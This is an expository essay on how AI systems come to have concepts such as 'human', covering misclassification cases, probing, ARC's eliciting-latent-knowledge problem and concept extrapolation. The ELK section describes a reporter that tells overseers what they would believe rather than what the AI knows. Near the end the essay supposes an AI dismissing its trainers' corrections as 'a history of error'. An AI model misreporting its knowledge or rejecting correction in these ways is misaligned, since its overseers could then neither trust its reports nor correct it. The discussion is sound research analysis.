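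The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object. It switched between these two several times, then changed to "bicycle", back to "unknown object" and finally to "bicycle" again. At each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it didn't detect that she was crossing the road until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian. She was not at a crosswalk, and according to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

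Software was one factor, but the NTSB identified the car's human operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

We can interpret the software's failure in three ways.

On one reading, the category "pedestrian" meant *pedestrian*, and the software misapplied it because it was dark and Herzberg had a bicycle. Theories that base a category's meaning on the engineers' intentions, or on what they built it to track, support this reading. One test would be to put a person without a bicycle in the same place in daylight. If the software classified her as a pedestrian, the darkness and the bicycle would be a good explanation for the mistake.

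On one reading, the car's pedestrian category meant something like *person near a crosswalk*, so the car applied it correctly when it left Herzberg out. Informational theories favour this reading if the category varied with the presence of people near crosswalks. Neander's version of teleosemantics also favours it if training selected the category to respond to such people. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quotes a safety board report that the car couldn't classify something as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. Engineers could test this by adding a crosswalk to the car's map and changing nothing else.

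On one reading, the category had no determinate content because it responded to a jumble of features that corresponds to no particular concept. Kripke's sceptic would say this about every category, but Cappelen and Dever allow that some AI systems' categories may lack determinate content even if most have it. The changing labels seem to support this reading, although a person peering into the dark may also change her mind several times about what she sees. A better test would vary small details, such as the angle of the bicycle, and check whether the labels followed any stable rule.

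The NTSB's full report gives a reason to doubt the second reading in its simple form. The software could predict that people away from a crosswalk would cross the road as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians, so it must have been able to classify some of them correctly. Perhaps the presence of a crosswalk affected how readily the software applied the category "pedestrian" but was not part of the category itself.

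Even perfect road tests would show only what triggered the category, not what it meant. If adding a crosswalk to the map did change the label, an externalist could still say that the category meant *pedestrian* and that the software relied on a false assumption about where pedestrians cross, much as Burge's patient had a false belief about where arthritis occurs. Assessing that claim would require the training records, including what Uber told its labellers to do with jaywalkers. The right repair also depends on what the category meant, because better sensors might help a car that misapplies the right concept, but would only help a car with the wrong concept to apply it more accurately.

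*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) shows how careful controls can distinguish between similar interpretations of a result. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders used photographs of objects in which people see faces, such as electrical outlets, and chose faces that people had judged non-human. They asked vision models whether each face was human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They then repeated the question with the face's parts shuffled, with another piece of the same photograph, and with a plain patch of the face's average colour.

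| What the model saw | LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" | Qwen2-VL answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| The face-like object | 59% | 51% |
| The same object with its parts shuffled | 25% | 59% |
| Another piece of the photograph | 12% | 52% |
| A plain patch of colour | 0% | 100% |

The two models look similar on the objects themselves. But LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the face, while Qwen2-VL evidently was not, since it described a person every time the researchers asked it to describe plain patches of colour.

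LLaVA-1.5's answers depend on how the question is worded. With the original question, the model looks as if it is correctly applying a different concept, perhaps *face-like pattern*. When the prompt mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, the model answered "human" for 96 per cent of the objects and for every patch of colour. If a small change of wording alters what an answer responds to, it is hard to say that the answer has one definite content. But these are small or fairly old models, and a leading model of late 2026 might do much better.

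### Defining a concept and applying it

The care company could also ask the robot's language model what a human is. If a person gave a good definition, it would be fairly strong evidence that they had the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is weaker evidence from a machine. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. If machines misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, those questions may miss their mistakes.

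One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they got about 28 per cent of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. They also failed in about 40 per cent of attempts to produce an example or edit one as instructed. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't fit it, and then recognised that the line didn't rhyme.

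A model might fail in this way because it has a consistent but mistaken concept or because it has no consistent concept at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked the same models to classify what they had produced. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its original answers about 32 per cent of the time, which suggests an inconsistent concept. For the reasoning model o3-mini, the figure was less than 2 per cent.

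The study's comparison with people is weak. It gives examples of mistakes the researchers think nobody who understood the concept would make, but it reports no matching test of people, and plenty of students can define a sonnet and still write a bad one. The models it tested are also old by now. The more recent *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examined a similar gap in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. On one set of stories, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points higher on explicit questions about people's minds than when they had to use the answers to predict what those people would do. On another set the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and some of the paper's methods partly closed the larger gaps.

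*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that models succeed and fail in ways unlike any natural intelligence, and that this may reveal something about what we mean by "concept". So the care robot's success in one use of "human" may not carry over to another, and the company would have to test separately whether the robot can define the word, recognise humans, count them, and search for one who is missing.

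### What a probe can find

Behavioural tests cover only the cases that inspectors think of, so researchers also look inside. The commonest tool is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that they train on a model's internal activity. For each picture, they record the numbers that one part of the network produces, which form a vector x. They then look for weights w and a constant b that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

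as close as possible to 1 for pictures of humans and to 0 for the rest. The network itself doesn't change. If the probe succeeds, there is a direction in the network's activity along which humans and other things separate.

A sufficiently powerful probe could pick out most humans from the raw camera image alone. Its success on a network's internal states therefore would not show that the network represents humans, because the probe could be doing the recognising. Researchers use linear probes partly because they are too simple to do much of the recognising themselves.

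Even a simple probe can memorise labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. To study whether language models represent parts of speech, such as noun and verb, they trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and a second to predict an arbitrary label they had given each word. Because the labels were arbitrary, the second probe could succeed only by memorising them. They called the difference between the two probes' accuracies *selectivity*.

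Suppose researchers probe the care robot with many pictures of the same 100 residents and 100 mannequins, and that x contains 1,000 numbers. A linear probe has 1,001 adjustable numbers, so it may easily memorise all 200 individuals. If it scores 97 per cent on "human or mannequin" and 95 per cent on labels assigned to the 200 by coin toss, its selectivity is only 2 points, and its success reveals little about the robot. If the coin-toss score is 55 per cent instead, memorisation is a poor explanation for the 97 per cent.

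Even a selective probe may find information that the network carries but does not use. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes could recover properties of sentences that a model did not need for the task it had learned. The probe is also a classifier trained on labels, so its success does no more than the detector's to settle the choice between H, L and T.

### Information, use and error

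The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed stricter conditions in a 2023 paper on language models. Harding argued that part of a network represents a property only if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the part can misrepresent the property, making the system behave as though it were present when it isn't.

A successful probe is evidence only for the first requirement. To check the second, researchers can remove the information and see whether the robot gets worse at finding people. For the third, they can switch the state on in an empty room and see whether the robot starts a rescue. Coelho Mollo and Millière also required information and the possibility of error, but they explained error by a system's history. Harding's requirements are more practical because researchers can test them on a finished system.

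However, these three requirements don't distinguish H from L. Suppose the robot's state responds to anything that looks human. This state carries information about living humans, since most things that look human are living humans. The robot uses the state, and a mannequin can trigger it when no human is there. The state thus seems to satisfy all three requirements for both H and L, so the disjunction problem remains.

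Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for a different kind of state that works like a belief. It should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. They had reason to ask for more than accuracy, because they had found in earlier work that probes that had learned to separate true sentences from false ones could fail when a "not" was added. If a probe rates both "there is a human in this room" and "there is no human in this room" as probably true, it is not detecting a belief about the room.

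Coherence and uniformity are useful tests for the care robot because they connect recognition with thought. If the same state is active when the robot sees a resident, hears her, and infers from an empty chair at lunch that she is somewhere else, that state probably isn't just about a visual pattern. This would be evidence against L, but weaker evidence against T, since a labeller who heard the same voice and saw the same chair would draw the same conclusion.

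### Changing a state on purpose

Interventions are the most direct way to find out what a system uses. Once researchers have a direction w, they can push the network's activity along it,

x′ = x + αw,

where α controls how hard they push, or erase whatever lies along it,

x′ = x − ((w·x) / (w·w)) w,

and then let the network carry on from x′. Flipping the recorded state of a square in Othello-GPT was an intervention of this kind. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in one of their Claude models, a direction that was active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.

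Interventions could show which concept the care robot's planner uses. Suppose researchers have found one direction for H and another for L. They put the robot in front of a mannequin, which activates the L direction but not the H direction, and the robot starts to lift it. If the robot stops when they erase L, but carries on regardless of what they do to H, its planner is using L.

Such experiments can also mislead. A large change to an internal state may put the network into a condition it never reaches in ordinary use, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Erasing a state may have no effect because the network keeps the same information elsewhere. Researchers must also first find separate directions for H and L, which requires correctly labelled cases where the two differ.

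### A reporter that says what people would believe

People may not always know the truth, especially if an AI understands a situation much better than they do. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and is very good at predicting what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may know the diamond is gone, but its owners still see a diamond.

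The owners could train a second component, a reporter, to read the AI's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases. One translates the information in the AI's internal states into plain language. The other works out what a person looking at the camera footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

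Suppose the question in the care home is "Is Mrs Evans in bed?" and the staff, who supply the training answers, sometimes mistake a heap of pillows for her. As with the plastic strawberries, the staff's mistakes favour the reporter that predicts what people believe. Better checking would remove this advantage without giving one to the reporter that translates what the robot knows. If the answers contained no mistakes, both reporters would score 100 per cent, and they would differ only on a later night when the pillows fooled everyone except the robot.

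This is again the choice between H and T. Preferring simple reporters may not help, because the robot may already have a model of the staff that a reporter can consult. If the robot represents the world in unfamiliar terms, translating its knowledge may be harder than consulting that model. The 2021 report describes several ways of penalising the wrong reporter and, for each, a case in which it could fail.

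### Finding gliders

ARC later tried to avoid training on people's answers. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the idea with a toy world, an endless grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, simple rules determine each cell's next state from its neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

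Imagine scientists who can't see the grid and know nothing about its rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001 per cent of steps. It actually does so on 0.01 per cent of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider.

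The scientists train a model to predict the sensors, and it learns to simulate the whole grid. ARC proposes looking inside the model for why the pattern is so common. If we treat every cell as independent, the model's workings give no reason to expect the pattern. But if we add that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear and meet nothing on their way, the expected rate rises to about 0.004 per cent, 40 times the rate for coincidence. To judge a new case, the scientists check whether those events happened in the simulation, so nobody has to label anything as a glider.

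The care robot's designers could start from the fact that a human face, a voice, warmth and sensible answers tend to occur together. In the robot's world model, they occur together because one living body produces them all. In a mannequin with a heater and a loudspeaker, separate devices produce the same signs, so that explanation doesn't apply. Starting from what explains the signs together is a promising way to get from L to H, because an image on the camera can't explain what the microphone hears, and the explanation has to involve something in the room.

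One difficulty is that rare causes also contribute to the correlation. ARC supposes that gliders explain 99.99 per cent of it and that another arrangement of cells, called an acorn, explains the rest. ARC proposes accepting any explanation that covers at least 99.9 per cent of the correlation, and flagging a new case if at least one accepted explanation does not cover it. An explanation that ignores acorns meets this threshold, so the method flags cases caused by acorns.

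Unfortunately, it may flag too much. A machine called a glider gun can produce ordinary gliders, but if no gun appeared in training, the usual explanation doesn't cover them, because it includes how gliders form. Similarly, the robot might reject a resident who came in through a window with the fire brigade. ARC suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of the two sensors' firing, which would be the glider rather than whatever produced it. For the robot, it would be the resident's body rather than the way she arrived.

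A subtler problem is that every new case has some unusual property. If a resident wears a purple hat, an explanation restricted to people without purple hats still covers nearly all the training cases but excludes her. By this reasoning, the robot would flag everyone. ARC hopes to rule out restrictions that add nothing to an explanation, but it hadn't defined "explanation" precisely enough to test the proposal and said it wasn't sure the proposal would work.

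If a single computer inside a mannequin controlled its face, voice and warmth, those signs would have a common cause, but not the one that explained them in training. The method could therefore still flag the mannequin as unfamiliar, but the designers would have to decide whether it counted as human.

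## Cases that past usage does not decide

Suppose the computer inside that mannequin runs a detailed scan of the brain of Mrs Evans, who lived in the care home until she died. It talks as she did, remembers her children's names and asks the staff not to switch it off. If the building catches fire, should a robot told to keep humans safe carry the computer out? Inspectors could know everything about the robot's training and internal states and still not know the answer, because nobody has ever had to decide whether such a thing is human.

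Philosophers disagree about whether the meaning of "human" already settles cases like this. If it does, the robot can get the answer wrong, even though no past example could have taught it the right one. Otherwise, the robot can't be wrong until somebody decides the answer.

### Ancient Greeks and life support

Some of these cases have already happened. In 1990 an American woman, Terri Schiavo, suffered a heart attack that left her in a state that *Deader than dead* (Yong, 2011) describes as "wakeful unconsciousness". Her husband wanted to end her life support, but her parents wanted to continue it. After a long legal battle, doctors removed her feeding tube in March 2005, and she died 13 days later.

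In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used Terri Schiavo's case to show a limit on what examples can teach. An AI trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would have no examples of people who went on breathing for years with a ruined brain, because there was no life support. The people labelling the pictures would never have had to ask whether breathing matters more than thinking, so their views on that question could not have affected the labels. However many pictures the AI studied, they would not help it decide whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder.

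This problem is worse than the waxwork problem because someone who knows that a figure is made of wax can correct its label, but the people who labelled the Greek pictures had no answer about life support to give.

Yudkowsky's fuller account, *Unnatural Categories*, compares two poisons. One destroys a kidney, and the other destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing in a hospital. People call only the second fatal, although both destroy an organ. Yudkowsky thinks they draw the line there because they care more about brains than kidneys. He calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends on values in this way.

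The line between alive and dead also helps with prediction, since nobody will ever have a conversation with the second victim. But a learner trained only to predict could record that the victim breathes and does not talk, without ever having to determine which of these facts makes someone alive or dead.

*Unnatural Categories* adds that ordinary categories usually come with a test. If you can't tell whether a strange object is a paperclip, you can see whether it holds paper together. That test doesn't settle the question for an AI whose goal is to make paperclips for their own sake, because the AI isn't trying to hold paper together. Keeping humans safe is likewise the care robot's final goal, so there is no further purpose that could decide a doubtful case.

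The two sides in the Schiavo case could agree that she was a living member of the human species. George, in *Terri Schiavo*, says the divide is between people who hold that every human life has equal worth and people who value the life of a person but not "mere biological human life". A survey might not help the designers choose. Yong reports that people see patients in a vegetative state as "deader than corpses", which is hard to fit on any scale from living to dead.

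Other cases separate different things that normally go together in a human being.

| Case | Living organism of our species | Can think and talk | Human-shaped body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical resident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient in a vegetative state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brain-dead patient on a ventilator | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Frozen embryo | Yes | No | No |
| Scan of Mrs Evans | No | Yes | No |

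If none of the last four cases appears among the million test images, the detector's score is the same however it would classify them.

### Robots that listen for an accent

In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots may not injure a human being, yet on the planet Solaria a robot overseer attacks a visitor called D.G. According to the Asimov Wiki's plot summary, another robot works out that the overseer counts people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent. The overseer follows its law exactly but applies "human" to fewer people than we do. D.G. realises that this also endangers the Solarians, because a robot might attack any of them after a slip in pronunciation.

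English speakers settled long ago that foreigners are human, so by the standard of the English word the overseer is wrong about the visitor, whatever its makers told it. Nobody has settled whether a scan like Mrs Evans's is human. A good theory of new cases should explain this difference rather than treat every unfamiliar case as open.

### Is the scan human?

If "human" works as Putnam thought "water" did, the nature that typical humans share already settles whether the scan is human. That nature includes having human cells and human ancestors. The scan has no cells, so it would not be human, just as XYZ was not water in 1750.

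But typical humans share more than one nature. Putnam accepted that the importance of a property depends on people's interests, although he gave priority to the structures that science studies. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) point out in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Someone who cares about memory and conversation could say that the nature typical humans share is the organisation of their brains, and the scan has that too.

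The staff could leave the question to experts, as Putnam left elms to botanists, but they would first have to choose the experts. A geneticist would find no DNA in the computer, while a neurologist might find every pattern of activity she would expect from Mrs Evans. Experts also sometimes decide an answer rather than discover it. The astronomers who reclassified Pluto in 2006 had learned a good deal about the outer solar system, but no measurement forced them to define "planet" as they did. If the experts on humans discover the answer, they are only reporting what the hidden nature settles. If they choose it, it is unclear why training in genetics should qualify anyone to choose whom a robot rescues.

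The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that in many such cases there is no answer to discover. In 1945 he introduced the idea of open texture. A word has open texture if its established use and the facts could leave open whether it applies to something. He asked what we should say if the cat next door grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. People have always taken for granted that cats don't do these things, and they have never agreed on what to say if one did.

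Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. We could make "tall" precise by agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. We can't remove open texture this way, because we don't know which case will raise the next doubt. The word "mother" seemed precise until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child.

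On Waismann's account, the scan is not yet either human or not human. Shapiro and Roberts say that a community can simply decide such cases, let the word develop two senses, or coin new terms, such as "gestational mother". This account handles the Solarian overseer well, because established use does settle that D.G. is human.

Many philosophers would exempt natural kinds from open texture because they expect science to find the exact boundaries. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature has such boundaries, but they note that biology covers only creatures on this planet, or at least creatures with a similar evolutionary history. A brain scan has no such history, so biology may not cover it. That makes Waismann's answer more plausible than Putnam's here. But it doesn't help the robot, which has to act before anyone has decided, and the community also needs some way to decide well.

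Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, suggests where such guidance might come from. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some of our concepts, but that we may still care a great deal that AIs extend them our way. Philosophers typically go back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles, revising each until they fit together. The care home's staff might begin with a strong feeling that Mrs Evans is in the computer. Then someone points out that the computer could run two copies of her, and they have to ask whether both would be Mrs Evans, and whether their first feeling was right. The robot's answer would be wrong if the staff would reject it after thinking this way, even if some other kind of mind could reach it without a mistake in logic.

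Another of Asimov's stories, "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", illustrates Carlsmith's worry. Two robots think carefully about what makes something human. They conclude that being made of flesh is not essential, and that they are the only true humans.

Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be capable of human-style philosophy, and thinks it will be harder to make them disposed to use it. He also admits that people reflect differently, so designers have to ask whose philosophy they want. This seems a serious limitation, because Schiavo's husband and parents had years to think and still disagreed.

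He worries less about many borderline cases, because whatever makes a case doubtful may also make it less important. For example, someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive. This reasoning is reasonable for the pattern, but not for Schiavo or for a scan that asks not to be switched off.

Carlsmith adds that an AI will often be able to ask people what they want. Sometimes, though, the way it asks will determine the answer. The same staff may say yes to "Shall I fetch Mrs Evans?" and no to "Shall I fetch the computer from the day room?" Carlsmith raises this difficulty about the concept of manipulation, which he thinks AIs will need to extend well from early on. A robot that can predict the answer to each wording has to judge which wording is fair, and it can't settle that by asking another question.

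### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has tried to turn this skill into something engineers could build. *Concept Extrapolation* defines it as taking a concept from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. Its extreme example is defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains that a concept needs to be extrapolated when features that always occurred together no longer do. He calls this model splintering. Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor, as energy did when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Temperature has two, the quantity in modern physics and the feeling of warmth. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor.

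His formalism starts with a set of features, F, and a probability distribution, Q, over their values, which together make up a model of the world. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature, and Q would describe how they are related. A newer model might describe atoms bouncing around. To compare the models, you translate the features of one into those of the other and check whether the probabilities match. If all the atoms are of one type, the old gas laws reappear as a statistical summary of the new model. If there are several types, the match may be imperfect, in which case you have found an error in the old model.

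The care home version has two features, a living human body and a human mind. In the staff's old model, everything has both features or neither, but in the new one a few things have only one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Body and mind | 50% | 49% |
| Body only | 0% | 0.5% |
| Mind only | 0% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

The models differ by only one percentage point, but the old goal, "protect humans", now has four possible successors. A successor could require a body, a mind, both, or at least one of the two. All four give the same result for everything in the old model, so the old labels cannot be used to choose between them.

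Armstrong thinks the main challenge is getting the right successor onto the list, and that choosing from it is easier. His team tested this with pictures of faces. In training, every smiling face had "happy" written on it and every unsmiling one had "sad". When the system later met pictures in which the face and the word disagreed, it had to propose several things the labels might have meant. Armstrong found that unlabelled pictures help because they show which features can occur without each other. The care robot could likewise learn from unlabelled video that a human outline and breathing sometimes occur separately. But no video recorded before the first brain scan would show it a mind without a body.

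Armstrong suggests that a robot that can't tell which successor is right should compromise, for example by adding the logarithms of a plan's scores under each successor. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the robot would avoid any plan that scored zero under one of them. If it had enough time in a fire, it would rescue both the patient in a vegetative state and the scan. Armstrong accepts that such methods don't really work for values that are directly opposed. They would not have helped in the Schiavo case, where one side wanted the feeding to continue and the other wanted it to stop.

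The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder problem. The public record of Bitcoin transactions gets longer nearly every day, so it keeps reaching lengths nobody has seen before. Filan asked what stops an AI from concluding that people's values reverse when the record reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that no other human values behave like this, and that people would reject the idea if asked. The reply is sensible, but it depends on human judgement about which features are relevant, and the AI would already have to share that judgement. Armstrong says that designers may end up building some of it in by hand. He is also unsure whether his formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking. It is so general that he can easily produce toy examples in which extrapolation works and others in which it fails.

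Armstrong's later work uses the term "value generalisation". *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that the features an agent uses to represent the world depend on its goals. A wandering doctor may class rocks only as pretty or boring, in the way or not, while a geologist needs many more categories. By the same reasoning, a robot trained to lift people might have no feature for whether someone can think. Armstrong also argues that values are harder to generalise than facts. A system that only predicts can drop the concept "human" and track atoms instead, but one whose goal is to protect humans still needs something to play the role of that concept.

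*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) sets out a research programme with three parts. An AI should notice when a situation is new in a way that matters, work out which concepts bear on it, and then extend its values with less and less human help. Armstrong thinks current language models can already discuss competing values well if somebody has described the situation properly, but can't see when a description leaves out the important thing.

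Armstrong's evidence is a test based on an old anecdote in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes replies by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told a Claude model that a man had seized one of his "fellows" by the neck and was arguing that this fellow was too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude argued that the fellow was human and even mentioned the story about Plato, but never suggested that the fellow might be a chicken.

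Armstrong concedes that the wording was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a human. A commenter pointed out that the people in the story could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words describing it. A single trick question is weak evidence about what models lack, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on the description. This is a danger for a robot that learns about cases from people or its own cameras.

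### When the word is "good"

Designers may also want an AI to do what is good or right, and past usage could leave the reference of these words undecided in a different way. Some philosophers who believe that moral facts are natural facts apply the causal theory of reference to "good" as well as to "water". They hold that "good" refers to whatever property regulates the word's use in the appropriate way.

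In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a variant of Putnam's example called Moral Twin Earth. People on both planets use "good" to judge actions and to decide what to do. In the example, Earthlings' use of the word follows whatever produces the most happiness overall, while Twin Earthlings' use follows whatever a person could will as a universal law. The causal theory implies that the word refers to different properties on the two planets. If an Earthling calls an act "good" and a Twin Earthling calls it "not good", they could both be right and would only seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly wrong, because the two disagree about the same thing.

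In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen replies that Horgan and Timmons overlook part of the theory they attack. Richard Boyd, who developed the theory, held that a word refers to a property only if some causes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. If people on the two planets keep reasoning about what is good and their views converge, they were probably talking about the same property all along, and the theory fits Horgan and Timmons's intuition.

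Väyrynen argues that if the views never converge, and bias is not to blame, the planets must differ in some important way. Perhaps "good" plays a different role in the inhabitants' lives, or one planet began with too many false beliefs, or one uses unreliable methods. With any of these differences, it is no longer obvious that the word refers to the same thing on both planets, and the objection works only if this is obvious.

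This is a good defence of Boyd, although Väyrynen does not try to prove Boyd's condition correct. The condition has the odd consequence that two people arguing today may be unable to tell whether they really disagree, since that could depend on where centuries of further argument would lead.

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids the question of disagreement. In his example, you wake up in a hospital after crashing your spaceship, and an alien nurse asks whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. You say it is wrong. The nurse then tells you that you come from a planet where overall happiness regulates moral words, and that the crash has probably scrambled your moral judgement. Does this settle that pushing the man is right?

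Sinhababu thinks that if you learned that maximising happiness regulated your planet's use of "right", you would not have to accept that maximising happiness is right. By contrast, if you learned that XYZ regulated its use of "water", you would accept that water is XYZ. A reader who already favours maximising happiness may not feel the contrast, so Sinhababu offers another planet, where people call killing strangers "right". He also imagines you learning that racism and sexism will turn out to have been the strongest influences on moral words across the whole of history. You would not conclude that racism is right. Sinhababu argues that this also counts against Millikan's theory, which fixes a concept's content by the function that explains its survival, because you can always regard your concept as the product of "a history of error".

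All these papers are about human communities, so applying them to AI is an inference. If they do apply to AI, "good" does not mean "what people approved of" just because human approval shaped how an AI uses the word. The AI could then discover that its trainers had approved of something bad. It could also dismiss their corrections as part of a history of error, which might alarm its designers.

We can also try Sinhababu's test on "human". Suppose you learn that only people with a certain accent have ever regulated your community's use of the word. You might accept that your neighbours' word means something narrower than you thought, but you would not accept that it is fine to leave everyone else in a fire. So in a goal about protection, "human" is more like "good" than like "water".

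### A perfect record and a new case

Suppose two robots have detectors that agree with every judgement people have ever reached about who is human. When the care home catches fire, one robot classifies the scan of Mrs Evans as human and the other doesn't. If Putnam is right, one of them has made a mistake, but we can't tell which from their records. If Waismann is right, neither has made a mistake yet, and a later decision to call scans human wouldn't show that the second robot had misunderstood what the word meant on the night of the fire. If Carlsmith is right, a robot may be mistaken when judged against what its designers would conclude after reflection. The useful evidence would then be how it reasons about disputed cases, and a detector that only sorts pictures doesn't reason about them.

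So a classifier that is perfect on past cases could be wrong about a new one, or the new case could have no right answer. The robot still has to act, and *Unnatural Categories* mentions the cautious policy of treating anything that might be a person as a person. The advantage is that the staff can switch off a rescued computer later but can't recover a burned one. The policy works only while the robot has time to rescue everyone. If it can carry either the computer or a resident who is certainly human, treating both as people gives it no basis for choosing.
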